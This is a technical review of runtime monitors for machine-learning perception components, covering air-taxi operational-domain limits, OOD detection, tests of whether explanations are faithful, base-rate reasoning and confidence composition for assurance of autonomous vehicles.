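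They also tested the monitors on hazardous errors, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead. The fuzzy monitor caught none of these and rejected 3.2% of the images. The neural network caught about 85% of them but also rejected 77% of the images without one. None of the monitors clearly beat random rejection, although the test contained only around ten hazardous errors. These results don't support the paper's claim that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the others. The fuzzy monitor's rules seem more useful for helping engineers define an operational design domain than for deciding whether a car should brake.

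### An air taxi that looks for people

A learned rule depends on the conditions in its data, but engineers can set limits directly on quantities they know affect the network. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, did this at the German Aerospace Center. Their example is an air taxi with a downward-facing camera and a network that looks for people on the landing site. If the network finds anyone, the aircraft must not land. The team tested the system on a six-rotor drone, with mannequins in place of people.

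They set separate limits for the aircraft and the network, because an aircraft can fly safely in conditions that make the network unreliable.

| Condition | Aircraft | Network | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | People look smaller from higher up |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Fast flight can cause blur |
| Camera angle | −45° to +45° | −10° to +10° | People look different from the side |
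| Position | the airfield | four overlapping zones on the airfield | The background stays familiar |

Each of the network's limits has its own sub-monitor. The height monitor takes the aircraft's altitude from satellite positioning and subtracts the height of the ground on a terrain map. If the aircraft is at 130 metres and the ground below is at 70 metres, the alarm can show "height 60 m, maximum 50 m". The team chose the limits using the available training data and engineering judgement. A breach therefore means the network is outside the conditions the team prepared it for, even if it still finds everyone.

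An OOD monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, which is low when an image has little contrast. It compares these measures with fixed limits and with their distribution in the training images. A safety switch accepts the network's output only if the flight conditions and the image both pass. The pilot sees the camera image with the current height, speed, camera angle and zone status. In the proposed design, a warning light and a count of recent rejections help the pilot decide whether to abort.

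The team made twelve flights in October 2022 and recorded 6,993 images. On some flights they deliberately broke the limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They labelled a random sample of 587 images. Over the whole sample, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. On images within the limits for height, speed and camera angle, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct.

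The monitor identified images on which the network did badly, and someone else has to check the landing site in those cases. It did not make the network better at finding people, and even within the limits the network missed 13% of the mannequins. Most of the breaches were large, so the flights don't show whether 50 metres is a better limit than 45 or 60.

On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate blur. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, so height, speed and camera angle were within their limits. Brightness, saturation and entropy also looked normal. Only the edge measure, which is the share of pixels that belong to an edge, changed. It never rose above 0.01 with the tape or fell below 0.1 on the comparison flights, so any threshold between these values would have separated the two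 sets of images.

Nobody had listed tape on the lens as a condition, but the experts who helped choose the image measures had included one for edges. An alarm from this measure would indicate that the image had lost its edges. An engineer would still have to work out whether the cause was tape, fog or a misted lens. The monitors were not yet connected to the autopilot, so the flights didn't test an automatic response.

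### What the aviation guidance asks for

Torens and colleagues designed their monitors around guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which published Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI in March 2024. Developers following the guidance define the operating conditions of the whole system, including specific limitations and assumptions. They must then define the parameters of the learned component's domain and trace them to the system's parameters. During operation, the system must be able to check that inputs stay within the specified boundaries, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution".

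The two parts of that phrase need different monitors. A monitor can check a range against written limits, but checking a distribution requires some form of OOD detection. Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, likewise list two tasks: supervising the environmental conditions and checking whether operating conditions match the training distribution. Under the guidance, users should also receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act. A message such as "Height 60 m, maximum 50 m" serves that purpose better than an unexplained alarm because the pilot then knows to descend.

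EASA's definition of the operational design domain allows one parameter's range to depend on another's, but Torens and colleagues set their limits for speed and height independently. Their limits allow 10 metres per second at any height from 20 to 50 metres, although at that speed the ground moves across a downward-facing camera's image two and a half times as fast at 20 metres as at 50. Lowering the maximum speed near the ground would fit the risk of blur more closely.

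*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that the guidance offers less help with turning broad assumptions into limits. In Torens and colleagues' definitions, for example, the aircraft's domain requires good weather, but the network's list of flight conditions has no weather limit. No sub-monitor measures visibility either. The image measures may respond to haze, but nobody has established which of their values correspond to good weather.

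EASA is now turning its guidance into rules, but its detailed specifications on trustworthy AI are still proposals. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a proposal for these specifications from 10 November 2025, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

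EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 3 of the concept paper in June and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft covers symbolic AI, which includes logical rules, and systems that may operate with a remote user or no user. The air-taxi design hands control to a human pilot when the network leaves its domain. A system with nobody to take over would have to choose its own response, so it would need to identify the failed condition in a form that software can use.

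### What each approach misses

When a monitor checks a measurement against a written limit, the same comparison raises the alarm and shows which condition failed. If the measured height is 60 metres and the limit is 50, nobody has to interpret a heatmap or name a group of activations to explain the alarm. Engineers can also test the limit by feeding in readings just above and below it.

These monitors can still be wrong if their measurements are wrong. If a terrain map puts the ground 15 metres too low, the height monitor will report the wrong height. Concept networks are less dependable than most instruments, because an unfamiliar image can cause errors in them as easily as in the network they are meant to protect. A report that a sign is red only describes the colour network's output, and the sign may be another colour.

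The larger weakness is that written conditions cover only what someone thought to list and found a way to measure. The tape on the drone's lens broke no limit on height, speed or camera angle. On the landing aircraft that Dario and colleagues studied, the OOD monitor responded to fog, which the operating-conditions monitor couldn't check for. Some assumptions, such as the one about the kinds of pedestrian the car meets, are easy to list but hard to measure.

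Learned detectors can respond to changes that nobody listed, and they are sometimes much more accurate than rules. In the primate test, the best learned detector had an AUROC of 99.59%, compared with 92.19% for the rules with network scores. But on traffic signs the rules improved the result slightly, so readable monitors aren't always less accurate. They work best when people know the subject well enough to write precise rules and the networks recognise the concepts reliably.

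Engineers can also add explanations to a learned detector they already use, whereas written rules may need new sensors, concept networks or labels. None of these three papers tested whether people respond better when an alarm shows which condition failed, so the benefit to a driver or pilot remains an assumption.

### Using both in one monitor

Kirchheim and colleagues already combine the two approaches by applying a learned score to images that satisfy the rules. A monitor for the car could extend this to three checks:

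1. Compare instrument readings, such as visibility, with their written limits.
2. Check rules about the image, such as whether a pedestrian's feet match the radar distance.
3. Score the whole image and the patch around each detected object with a learned OOD detector.

The monitor should run every check even after one has failed, since a car with a knocked camera can also drive into fog.

| Cause | Failed limit or rule | What the alarm can report |
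|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility of at least 100 m | Visibility is 60 m |
| Knocked camera | Feet position matches radar distance | Camera angle, road slope or radar reading is wrong |
| Unfamiliar pedestrian | None | The patch is unfamiliar, but no limit or rule has failed |

The report for the unfamiliar pedestrian is more useful than an ordinary OOD alarm. If the other checks are accurate, engineers can rule out poor visibility and a tilted camera, then use the patch, similar training images or learned concepts to investigate other possible causes. However, the camera rule can detect a tilt only when a pedestrian is in view. On an empty road, the whole-image score might be the only sign that the camera has been knocked out of position.

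A condition can also cover a period of time. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* combines statistical analysis with temporal and probabilistic monitors for a network that tracks a centreline. For the car, a monitor could check that the image never goes more than ten seconds without edges. It would ignore a brief splash on the lens but report a persistent blur.

Engineers can turn repeated unexplained alarms into new conditions. After the flight with tape, for example, the drone team could set the minimum edge measure to a value between 0.01 and 0.1. With Kirchheim and colleagues' design, engineers can add a concept network and rule without retraining the other networks. Salvi and colleagues' monitor can keep learning from new images or start a group from an example that an expert supplies.

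Every added check can also reject images that the network would have handled correctly, as the combined monitors on the landing aircraft did. These false alarms are easier to reduce when the monitor states which condition failed, because engineers can count how many come from each limit. If most came from the drone's 50-metre limit, the team could collect and label images from 50 to 60 metres, test the network on them, and raise the limit if the results were good enough.

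## Whether the explanation reports what the detector used

Two invented alarms, both using SMIRK's threshold of 0.004, illustrate the difference between a faithful explanation and a correct diagnosis. In the first, on a clear day, the detector reacts to a tree's shadow across the road because few training images contained shadows. None of the conditions in the safety argument has failed. In the second, a pedestrian with an umbrella crosses 10 metres ahead in fog. The detector scores only the patch around her, where the fog is too thin to matter, and reacts to the umbrella.

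| Scene | Explanation | Score | Score without the thing named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree's shadow, clear day | "Dark band across the road" | 0.0049 | 0.0012 |
| Umbrella, foggy day | "Fog has cut visibility to 60 m" | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |

Removing the shadow would end the alarm, so the explanation citing it is faithful, even though nothing relevant to safety has changed. The remark about fog is a correct diagnosis, but it is not a faithful explanation because clearing the fog would not change the score.

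Researchers don't always distinguish between whether an explanation reports what the detector used and whether it correctly describes the anomaly. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) calls its explanations largely faithful because they identified the right type of anomaly, logical or structural, in 73.8% of cases, but this figure measures how often the diagnosis was correct. *AnomalyJev* (2026) also uses "faithfulness" for a score that compares an explanation's claims with the true annotations of the image.

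Agreement with a model and accuracy about the world can conflict. *Faithful to What?* (2025) trained a simple linear formula to copy a neural network that predicted house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The copy made larger errors than the network on ordinary homes but smaller ones on the tenth with the highest incomes, where it could be more accurate only by departing from the network.

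### Why strange inputs may be the hardest to explain

An explainer often relies on the same internal features as the detector, and an unfamiliar input may make those features unreliable. The explanation may then misname a real activation, which Karmacharya and colleagues found more often on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. If this happens often, explanations are least reliable on the images that raise alarms.

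Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, describe one way it can happen. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary, which is a set of directions that represent a network's activations on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, the largest activations may lie along other directions. Lim and colleagues call the mismatch the faithfulness gap:

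Δ = ‖Π_OOD − Π_dec‖

Π_dec is the projection onto the dictionary's main directions, and Π_OOD is the projection onto the main directions of the unfamiliar activations. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If there is only one direction of each kind and the angle between them is θ, the gap is √2 sin θ. When the dictionary represents an activation along the unfamiliar direction, the activation loses a share sin²θ of its squared length, which is a quarter at 30 degrees and three-quarters at 60 degrees.

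Lim and colleagues rotated and rescaled the inputs to a small network step by step, and both the gap and the reconstruction error grew. They also tested explanations of language models on unfamiliar text. For one prompt, the model predicted "American", but the three features the researchers selected pointed away from words for nationalities. After they adjusted the dictionary to the new text, the same features, with the same activations, pointed towards those words.

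This supports the objection but doesn't settle how serious it is for alarms, because the experiments concern networks' own computations, not OOD detectors. Most of the language-model results compare ways of repairing a dictionary, so they don't measure how much less faithful explanations became on unfamiliar text. A small gap doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. When Lim and colleagues only rotated the dictionary of GPT-2, an older language model, the gap fell from 7.63 to 0, but the normalised effect of removing the explanation's highest-ranked features on the model's output also fell, from 0.74 to 0.44. Their full repair raised that effect to 0.96, using about 2,000 activations from the new conditions. Engineers could prepare such a repair in advance for fog, but not for a cause they hadn't thought of.

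The squared errors of SMIRK's pixels add up exactly to its score, however unusual the image is, and Shapley contributions add up exactly to the Mahalanobis distance they explain. With these explanations, only the step from the numbers to a word such as "fog" can introduce an error. When an explanation approximates the detector, engineers also need to test the approximation.

### Removing the named features and rescoring

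The table above already contains the simplest test, but engineers can't remove a real shadow from a real road. They have to edit the image:

1. Compute the score of the flagged image.
2. Replace the region that the explanation ranks highest with a fill-in, such as grey, blur or random noise.
3. Compute the score again.
4. Do the same for randomly chosen regions of equal size.

If the explanation is faithful, replacing the region it identifies should lower the score more than replacing random regions. Choi and colleagues instead use detection completeness to check whether the concepts alone can reproduce an OOD detector's performance.

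The result depends heavily on the fill-in. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 15 heatmap methods for an image classifier on over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods changed with the fill-in, so a researcher could choose a fill-in that makes a favoured method look good.

The same thing happens in a model with two inputs. Let the output be *x*₁ + 3*x*₂, with *x*₁ = 6 and *x*₂ = 1. Setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the output by 6, and setting *x*₂ to zero lowers it by 3, so *x*₁ seems more important. But adding a small amount of noise to *x*₂ changes the output three times as much as adding the same noise to *x*₁, so now *x*₂ seems more important. Both results are correct, because the first test measures how much each input contributes compared with zero, while the second measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input.

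Picard and colleagues also tried the reverse test, which starts from a completely filled-in image and restores the most important pixels first. The rankings were steadier, but 80% of the test's score came from images far outside the training distribution. None of the usual fill-ins removed information well without making the image less like the training data. Picard and colleagues proposed a fill-in made separately for each network, which improved this trade-off.

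Unfamiliar fill-ins are a bigger problem for an OOD detector because they can raise the score themselves. A faithful explanation would then fail the test. Engineers can try several fill-ins and give more weight to results that agree. Explanations that point to fog are even harder to test, since removing fog means replacing the whole image.

### Randomising the detector's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether explanations depend on a network's learned weights. They computed heatmaps for trained image classifiers, replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and computed the heatmaps again. A heatmap that stays the same after the weights are randomized cannot show what the network learned.

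Some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. Its maps hardly changed however many layers were random. Maps from plain gradients did change, as did those from GradCAM, which uses a late layer to mark broad regions. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after much of the network was random, but the pattern of positive and negative contributions had lost almost all resemblance to the original.

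A second version of the test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the pictures. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces similar images. A heatmap that outlines a pedestrian may therefore contain no information about why the detector raised an alarm.

To apply the test to an alarm, engineers have to randomise the component that computes the score, which in SMIRK is the autoencoder. If randomising the pedestrian network changes the explanation of a given patch's score, the tool is explaining the wrong component. An autoencoder has no labels to shuffle, but engineers could train a second one on foggy images. Explanations of that detector's alarms should then no longer attribute them to fog.

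An explanation that passes the test depends on the weights, but it may depend on them in the wrong way. Failing isn't conclusive either, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result varies with the data and the task. Guided backpropagation passed on specially built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both versions of the test to networks that locate objects, as the car's does, but the explanations it tests are of detections, not OOD alarms.

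### Repeating the explanation on nearly the same image

If two images are almost identical and the detector scores them almost equally, their explanations should agree. To test this, engineers can shift an image by a pixel, add faint noise, or use the next camera frame. They first check that the score has barely changed, then whether the explanation gives the same cause.

In the earlier three-feature example, fog gave a brightness of +1.5 and a contrast of −3, which contributed 6 and 15 to the score. Raising the brightness to +1.6 changes the contributions to about 6.6 and 15.2. Contrast still contributes more, so this explanation is stable. Heatmaps of a deep network can be less stable. Adebayo and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which researchers deliberately manipulated the explanations from saliency methods.

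An explanation can easily be stable without being faithful. A program that answered "fog" to every alarm would be perfectly stable, and guided backpropagation was stable even when the network was random. An unstable explanation may also be accurate if what the detector relies on changes from one frame to the next. Testing whether an explanation stays the same when the image barely changes is therefore most useful together with randomisation, which tests whether the explanation changes when the detector does.

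### Planting a known cause

The most direct test for the car uses causes that engineers have put there themselves:

1. Take ordinary images that the detector accepts.
2. Add synthetic fog that cuts visibility to 60 metres.
3. Keep the images whose scores now exceed the threshold.
4. Count how often the explanation names fog.
5. Plant other causes, such as a tilted view, and count how often the explanation names fog wrongly.

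Step 3 matters because only the fog changed between the accepted image and the flagged one. The fog therefore caused the alarm, and naming it is a correct diagnosis and faithful at the level of causes. Without that step, we could not rule out that the detector ignored the fog, as it did in the umbrella case.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a test of this kind on classifiers. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and made one class identifiable by a shortcut, which was a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that each network used its shortcut, they added the shortcut to images of other classes. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of its answers switched to the shortcut's class, and as ignoring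 it if fewer than 10% did.

The table compares heatmaps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Every image contained the tag. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Hand: tag used | Hand: tag ignored | Knee: tag used | Knee: tag ignored | Dogs: tag used | Dogs: tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
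| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps matched the tag nearly as well when the network ignored it as when the network relied on it. For the dogs, the plain gradient map matched the tag better when the network ignored it. An engineer looking at such a map could hardly tell whether the tag had mattered, and the same could happen with a conspicuous but irrelevant shadow. The methods were also poor at revealing reliance on the blurred background, the shortcut most like fog. A method that tested named concepts detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur.

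The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on a shortcut. Participants gave these a median of 4 when they saw no explanation, and 3 when they saw an explanation but hadn't been warned about possible shortcuts. Only participants who had been warned and saw the concept-based explanation clearly rejected them, with a median of 2. Explanations seem to work better for checking a suspected cause than for discovering an unknown one.

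Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information that people can't see. For each shortcut, they trained 100 classifiers that used it and 100 that didn't. They then tested whether a separate program could tell the two kinds apart from single explanations. On simple pictures of shapes, the program was right 83% of the time from heatmaps when the shortcut was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. From explanations that listed influential training images, it was right 88% and 80% of the time.

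They also criticised the similarity measure used in the table above. In one of their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map, so a high score may mean little. Comparing networks that used the tag with networks that ignored it is still informative, because the method and images are the same for both. For the car, the reply suggests training a program to read heatmaps of planted fog and tilted views, instead of having an engineer judge them by eye.

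### Results from anomaly detectors

Anomaly detectors resemble OOD detectors more than classifiers do, since they also score how unusual an input is. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested explanations of five kinds of anomaly detector for measurements recorded over time. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling combinations of features, included only 4% to 10% of the true causes in its top three suggestions. The paper's own method, which bases its comparisons on the system's normal behaviour, included 43% to 56%. Realistic comparisons evidently help, but about half the true causes were still missing from the top three.

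These figures don't show how many of the misses were unfaithful. If a pump failed and the detector reacted to a change in temperature, an explanation naming temperature would count as wrong even though it reported what the detector used. The check in step 3 of the fog test is meant to prevent this confusion.

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) builds the explanation into the detector instead of using a separate explainer. The detector checks the data along many directions and flags a point that is extreme along some of them. Those directions show which features were responsible. Diop reports that, when the responsible features were known in advance, these explanations were more accurate than those from SHAP and LIME, another tool that approximates a model. They also did better in tests that removed or restored features. The experiments used tables of measurements, so for camera images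 someone would still need to name the directions.

### When an imperfect explanation is good enough

Engineers accept many instruments that are sometimes wrong, provided they know how often, and the same argument could apply to explanations. If the explainer names fog in 95% of fog alarms and rarely names it in other alarms, the car can use the answer even if nobody understands how the explainer works. Pohland and Tomlin's trained language model named the cause of a low score in at least 98% of test images, so it might meet this standard for the six causes it had learned.

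This is a good reply to the demand for perfect faithfulness, but the error rate has to be measured under the conditions of the intended use. Engineers would have to test the actual detector, threshold and explainer together on images that raise alarms. They couldn't rely on a rate measured on classifier predictions or familiar images. They would also need realistic examples of each cause, because a detector may react to an artefact of synthetic fog that real fog lacks. Even a few tests on real fog would help check this.

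Explanations need to be scored for completeness as well as correctness, which *AnomalyJev* treats separately. If a car with a camera knocked out of alignment drives into fog, an explanation that names only the fog is correct but incomplete, and the camera goes unfixed.

The number of independent alarms also matters. If the explainer makes no mistakes on 300 alarms from separate drives, engineers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because a 1% error rate would produce at least one mistake in 300 about 95% of the time. When a person acts on the explanation, the test has to include that person, since the dog study found that useful information may not change anyone's decision. The probability that a named breach is real depends on how common each cause is, as well as on the explainer's error rate.

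Developers would have to repeat the measurement when the detector or the conditions change. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes something similar for hospital software in Britain, with developers tracking after release whether explanations still match the clinical logic they were validated against. The proposal is conceptual, and its worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system.

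The reply works best for causes on the engineers' list. Even if fog is unfamiliar to the detector, engineers can measure how well the explainer handles it. They can't do this for a cause that nobody has thought of, so the objection about unreliable features still applies there. A partial remedy is to let the explainer output "unknown" and to hold back one cause during development. Engineers could leave out dirty lenses, for example, and then count how often the explainer mistakes a dirty lens for fog. A low count would be encouraging, though a dirty lens may be easier to recognise as new than an unforeseen cause that the car meets later.

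## From an explanation to a named breach

Even a faithful explanation of an alarm is rarely stated in terms of assumptions. For example, "contrast is unusually low for this brightness" describes an image, while the safety argument is written in terms of visibility in metres. Engineers have to connect the two in advance by working out what signs would appear if each assumption were false, and what else could cause them.

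For the running example, the connections fit in a short table:

| Assumption | Observable signs that it is false | Explanations that would indicate it | Other causes of the same explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility is at least 100 m | Distant edges fade; a visibility instrument gives a low reading | Low contrast for the brightness, over the whole image | Misted lens, dirty windscreen, low sun |
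| The camera points at the training angle | The horizon moves in every image; pedestrians' feet don't match the radar distance | Horizon height contributes most to the score, in all weather | Long hill, radar fault |
| Pedestrians are of the kinds in the training data | One patch is unfamiliar in an ordinary scene | The patch around one person; similar training images show people dressed differently | Object that isn't a person, partly hidden pedestrian, fog, moved camera |

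Engineers fill in the table from left to right, but the car has to work backwards from an explanation to an assumption. This is less certain because one explanation can have several causes, so the last column is as important as the others, and it is easy to leave incomplete. The last row includes fog and a moved camera because *ATTA* (2023), a paper on finding unexpected objects in road scenes, reports that earlier detectors often mistook changes in weather or camera conditions for such objects. Hodge and colleagues mention worn sensor mountings that vibrate, which could blur the image and shift the horizon from frame to frame.

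An explanation can give the wrong cause and still lead to the right assumption. For example, it might attribute an alarm to fog when the car is in smoke, but visibility is below 100 metres either way, so the visibility assumption is breached. The same explanation would lead to the wrong assumption if the lens had misted over, because the visibility assumption would still hold and the lens would need wiping.

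*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying an update rate, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and someone with the authority to confirm or resolve the event for each monitored condition, in addition to the assumption and its signal. For example, the car might check visibility ten times a second, begin to slow within two seconds after visibility crosses the threshold, and let the driver confirm that the air has cleared.

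### How much a named cause raises the odds

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 independent frames breach the visibility assumption. The detector raises an alarm on 90 of these and on 495 of the other 9,900. Fog appears in the explanations for 80% of the alarms on breaching frames and 10% of the alarms on the other frames.

| Frames | Breach | No breach | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
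| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Alarm, fog named | 72 | 49.5 | 59% |
| Alarm, fog not named | 18 | 445.5 | 4% |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 0.1% |

The same result follows from odds. Before any alarm, the odds of a breach are 1 to 99. A breach makes an alarm 18 times as likely (90% against 5%) and, once there is an alarm, makes the explanation 8 times as likely to name fog. Multiplying by both factors gives odds of 144 to 99, or a probability of 59%.

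A car that responds only when the explanation names fog makes about 50 unnecessary responses, compared with 495 if it responds to every alarm. But it fails to respond to 28 of the 100 breaches instead of 10, because the detector misses 10 in either case and the explanation misnames another 18.

If visibility were ten times less likely to fall below 100 metres, an explanation that named fog would raise the chance of a breach to only 13%. People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake that *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) describes as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned people who build computer intrusion detectors about it in 2000. Erbacher revisits that warning in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) and finds that false-alarm rates in that field are mostly still around one in a hundred. In the example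 above, explanations wrongly name fog in only one of every 200 ordinary frames, yet 41% of the fog reports are wrong.

A test in which breaches are common can hide how many alarms would be false when breaches are rare. *Lost in Fog* (2026) examined a driving model that writes out its reasoning as it plans a path. The alarm fired when degrading the image changed this reasoning, and a frame counted as unsafe if the path deviated by more than 5 metres. In light fog, the alarm caught 76.5% of unsafe frames and flagged 3.7% of safe ones, and about 82% of alarms were correct. These figures imply that about 18% of the frames were unsafe. If only 1% had been unsafe and the alarm had caught and flagged the same percentages, about 17% of alarms would have been correct.

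Whether a 59% chance of a breach is high enough to act on depends on the response. Suppose that driving on in fog causes an average loss of 10 units, and that slowing down prevents all of that loss but causes a loss of 1 unit itself. Slowing down is then worthwhile whenever the chance of fog exceeds 10%, so an alarm justifies it even without an explanation. If the only possible response were to pull over, at a loss of 5 units, the chance would have to exceed 50%, and only the alarms attributed to fog reach that level.

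*RESCUE* (2026) made a similar comparison for monitors that stop a robot and reset it when they predict a failed task. One monitor caught 87.9% of failures but also interrupted 7.25% of the attempts that would have succeeded. It would have been worth using only if that rate were 1.01% or lower.

The car needs a probability to make such comparisons. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors typically report only whether a constraint is violated, and that it can be uncertain whether a scene belongs to a category such as rain or night. The car could choose between slowing down and pulling over if the monitor reported a "59% chance that visibility is below 100 m", but not if it reported only "visibility breached".

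### Why consecutive frames are weaker evidence

The calculation treats every frame as independent, but neighbouring frames show nearly the same road, light and vehicles. At ten frames a second, a camera records 10,000 frames in less than 17 minutes, and 100 foggy frames could come from ten seconds in one patch of fog. If the explainer mistakes a pale lorry for fog in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next.

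Suppose the explanation names fog in two frames in a row. If the frames were independent, the second report would multiply the odds of a breach by 144 again, and the chance of a breach would rise from 59% to 99.5%. If the second frame were an exact copy of the first, the chance would stay at 59%. Real video falls between these two cases, so engineers have to measure how much a second report raises the chance.

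The error rates are also uncertain. If the detector raises an alarm in 90 of 100 foggy frames from separate drives, its true detection rate probably lies between about 82% and 95%. That range is too narrow if all 100 frames come from one patch of fog, because the engineers have then tested only one example of fog.

Dario and colleagues dealt with this problem when they divided their landing images into training and validation sets. Images of the same runway were so similar that a random split would have put near-copies in both sets, so they kept each runway's images together. Engineers working on the car could likewise keep each drive's frames together and count patches of fog instead of foggy frames.

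### From an assumption to a requirement

Even when the car correctly identifies a false assumption, engineers have to know which requirements depend on it. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues address this with a method they call "assumption effect analysis", in which engineers consider each assumption and work out when its failure could lead to a safety violation.

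Their example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the ocean floor. It has to keep the pipeline within range of its side sonar and avoid obstacles, which it detects with a front sonar. Before the mission, engineers use software to calculate every state the vehicle could reach and prove that it will neither lose the pipeline nor hit an obstacle. The proof depends on six assumptions, but not all of them matter at every moment.

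| Assumption | No obstacle detected | Obstacle detected |
|---|---|---|
| A1: The vehicle is in a state from which the proof succeeded | needed | needed |
| A2: The vehicle moves as the model predicts | needed | needed |
| A3: The measured distance to the obstacle is accurate enough | not needed | needed |
| A4: The measured distance and heading to the pipeline are accurate enough | needed | needed |
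| A5: The detector has not missed an obstacle | needed | not needed |
| A6: The detector has not reported an obstacle that isn't there | not needed | needed |

If the vehicle has detected no obstacle, it isn't using a distance to one, so A3 doesn't matter. A6 doesn't matter either, because there is no detection that could be false. Once it has detected an obstacle, A5 no longer matters. In symbols, the proof applies when

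(no obstacle detected ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A4 ∧ A5) ∨ (obstacle detected ∧ A1 ∧ A2 ∧ A3 ∧ A4 ∧ A6)

where ∨ means "or". The formula printed in the paper has A5 and A6 the other way round, which contradicts the paper's own explanation. The version above follows the explanation. It also seems to allow for only one obstacle at a time, because a vehicle that has detected one rock could still miss another.

For the car, the assumption about kinds of pedestrian works much like A5. It matters most when the network detects nobody, since an unfamiliar person may be standing in the road. Once the network detects that person, the assumption no longer affects whether it misses them in that frame, but it still matters for anyone else nearby.

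### Combining confidence in several assumptions

The vehicle cannot check most of these assumptions directly. A3, for example, limits the difference between the measured and true distances to an obstacle, but the vehicle has only the measured distance. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore propose giving each assumption a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds. They then combine the estimates according to the formula.

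Suppose the vehicle has detected no obstacle, and its confidence is 0.98 in A1, 0.97 in A2, 0.95 in A4 and 0.90 in A5. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all four hold is the product, about 0.81. If confidence is 0.60 in A3 and 0.95 in A6, multiplying all six would give 0.46, and the vehicle might abandon its mission because of a distance measurement it isn't using.

Independence is often unrealistic. Murky water can blur the sonar image, which makes missed obstacles, false obstacles and wrong distances all more likely. Assuming independence can then make the estimate too low or too high, depending on the formula. If two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9 and always fail together, the chance that both hold is 0.90, but multiplying gives 0.81. If the system needs only one of two sensors to work, and they also have a 0.9 chance of working and always fail together,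 assuming independence gives 0.99 when the true chance is 0.90. Murky water could also mislead several monitors at once and make every estimate too high.

The position paper contains no experiments. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, a later paper by the same authors (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), tests the approach on a simulated underwater vehicle and on the mountain car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must gain speed on one slope to climb another. Only two assumptions were monitored for each system. For the vehicle, these were that its position and heading lay within the region where the proof succeeded, and that it moved as the model predicted. In about a third of the 194 runs, a stuck fin limited the vehicle's turns, which made the second assumption false.

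The team adjusted each monitor so that its confidence matched how often the assumption was true, then combined the two in several ways. The table gives the percentage chance that a moment followed by a safe outcome received higher confidence than one followed by an unsafe outcome.

| Monitor | Underwater vehicle | Mountain car |
|---|---|---|
| State assumption alone | 79.6 | 69.9 |
| Model assumption alone | 65.9 | 67.4 |
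| Weighted average | 80.7 | 74.2 |
| Product | 82.1 | 78.4 |
| Logistic regression | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Bayesian update over time | 91.7 | 76.0 |

Every combination did better than either monitor alone, though most of the gains for the underwater vehicle were small. The last two methods need data recorded from both monitors together, but the product needs only the separate monitors, so different teams could develop them independently.

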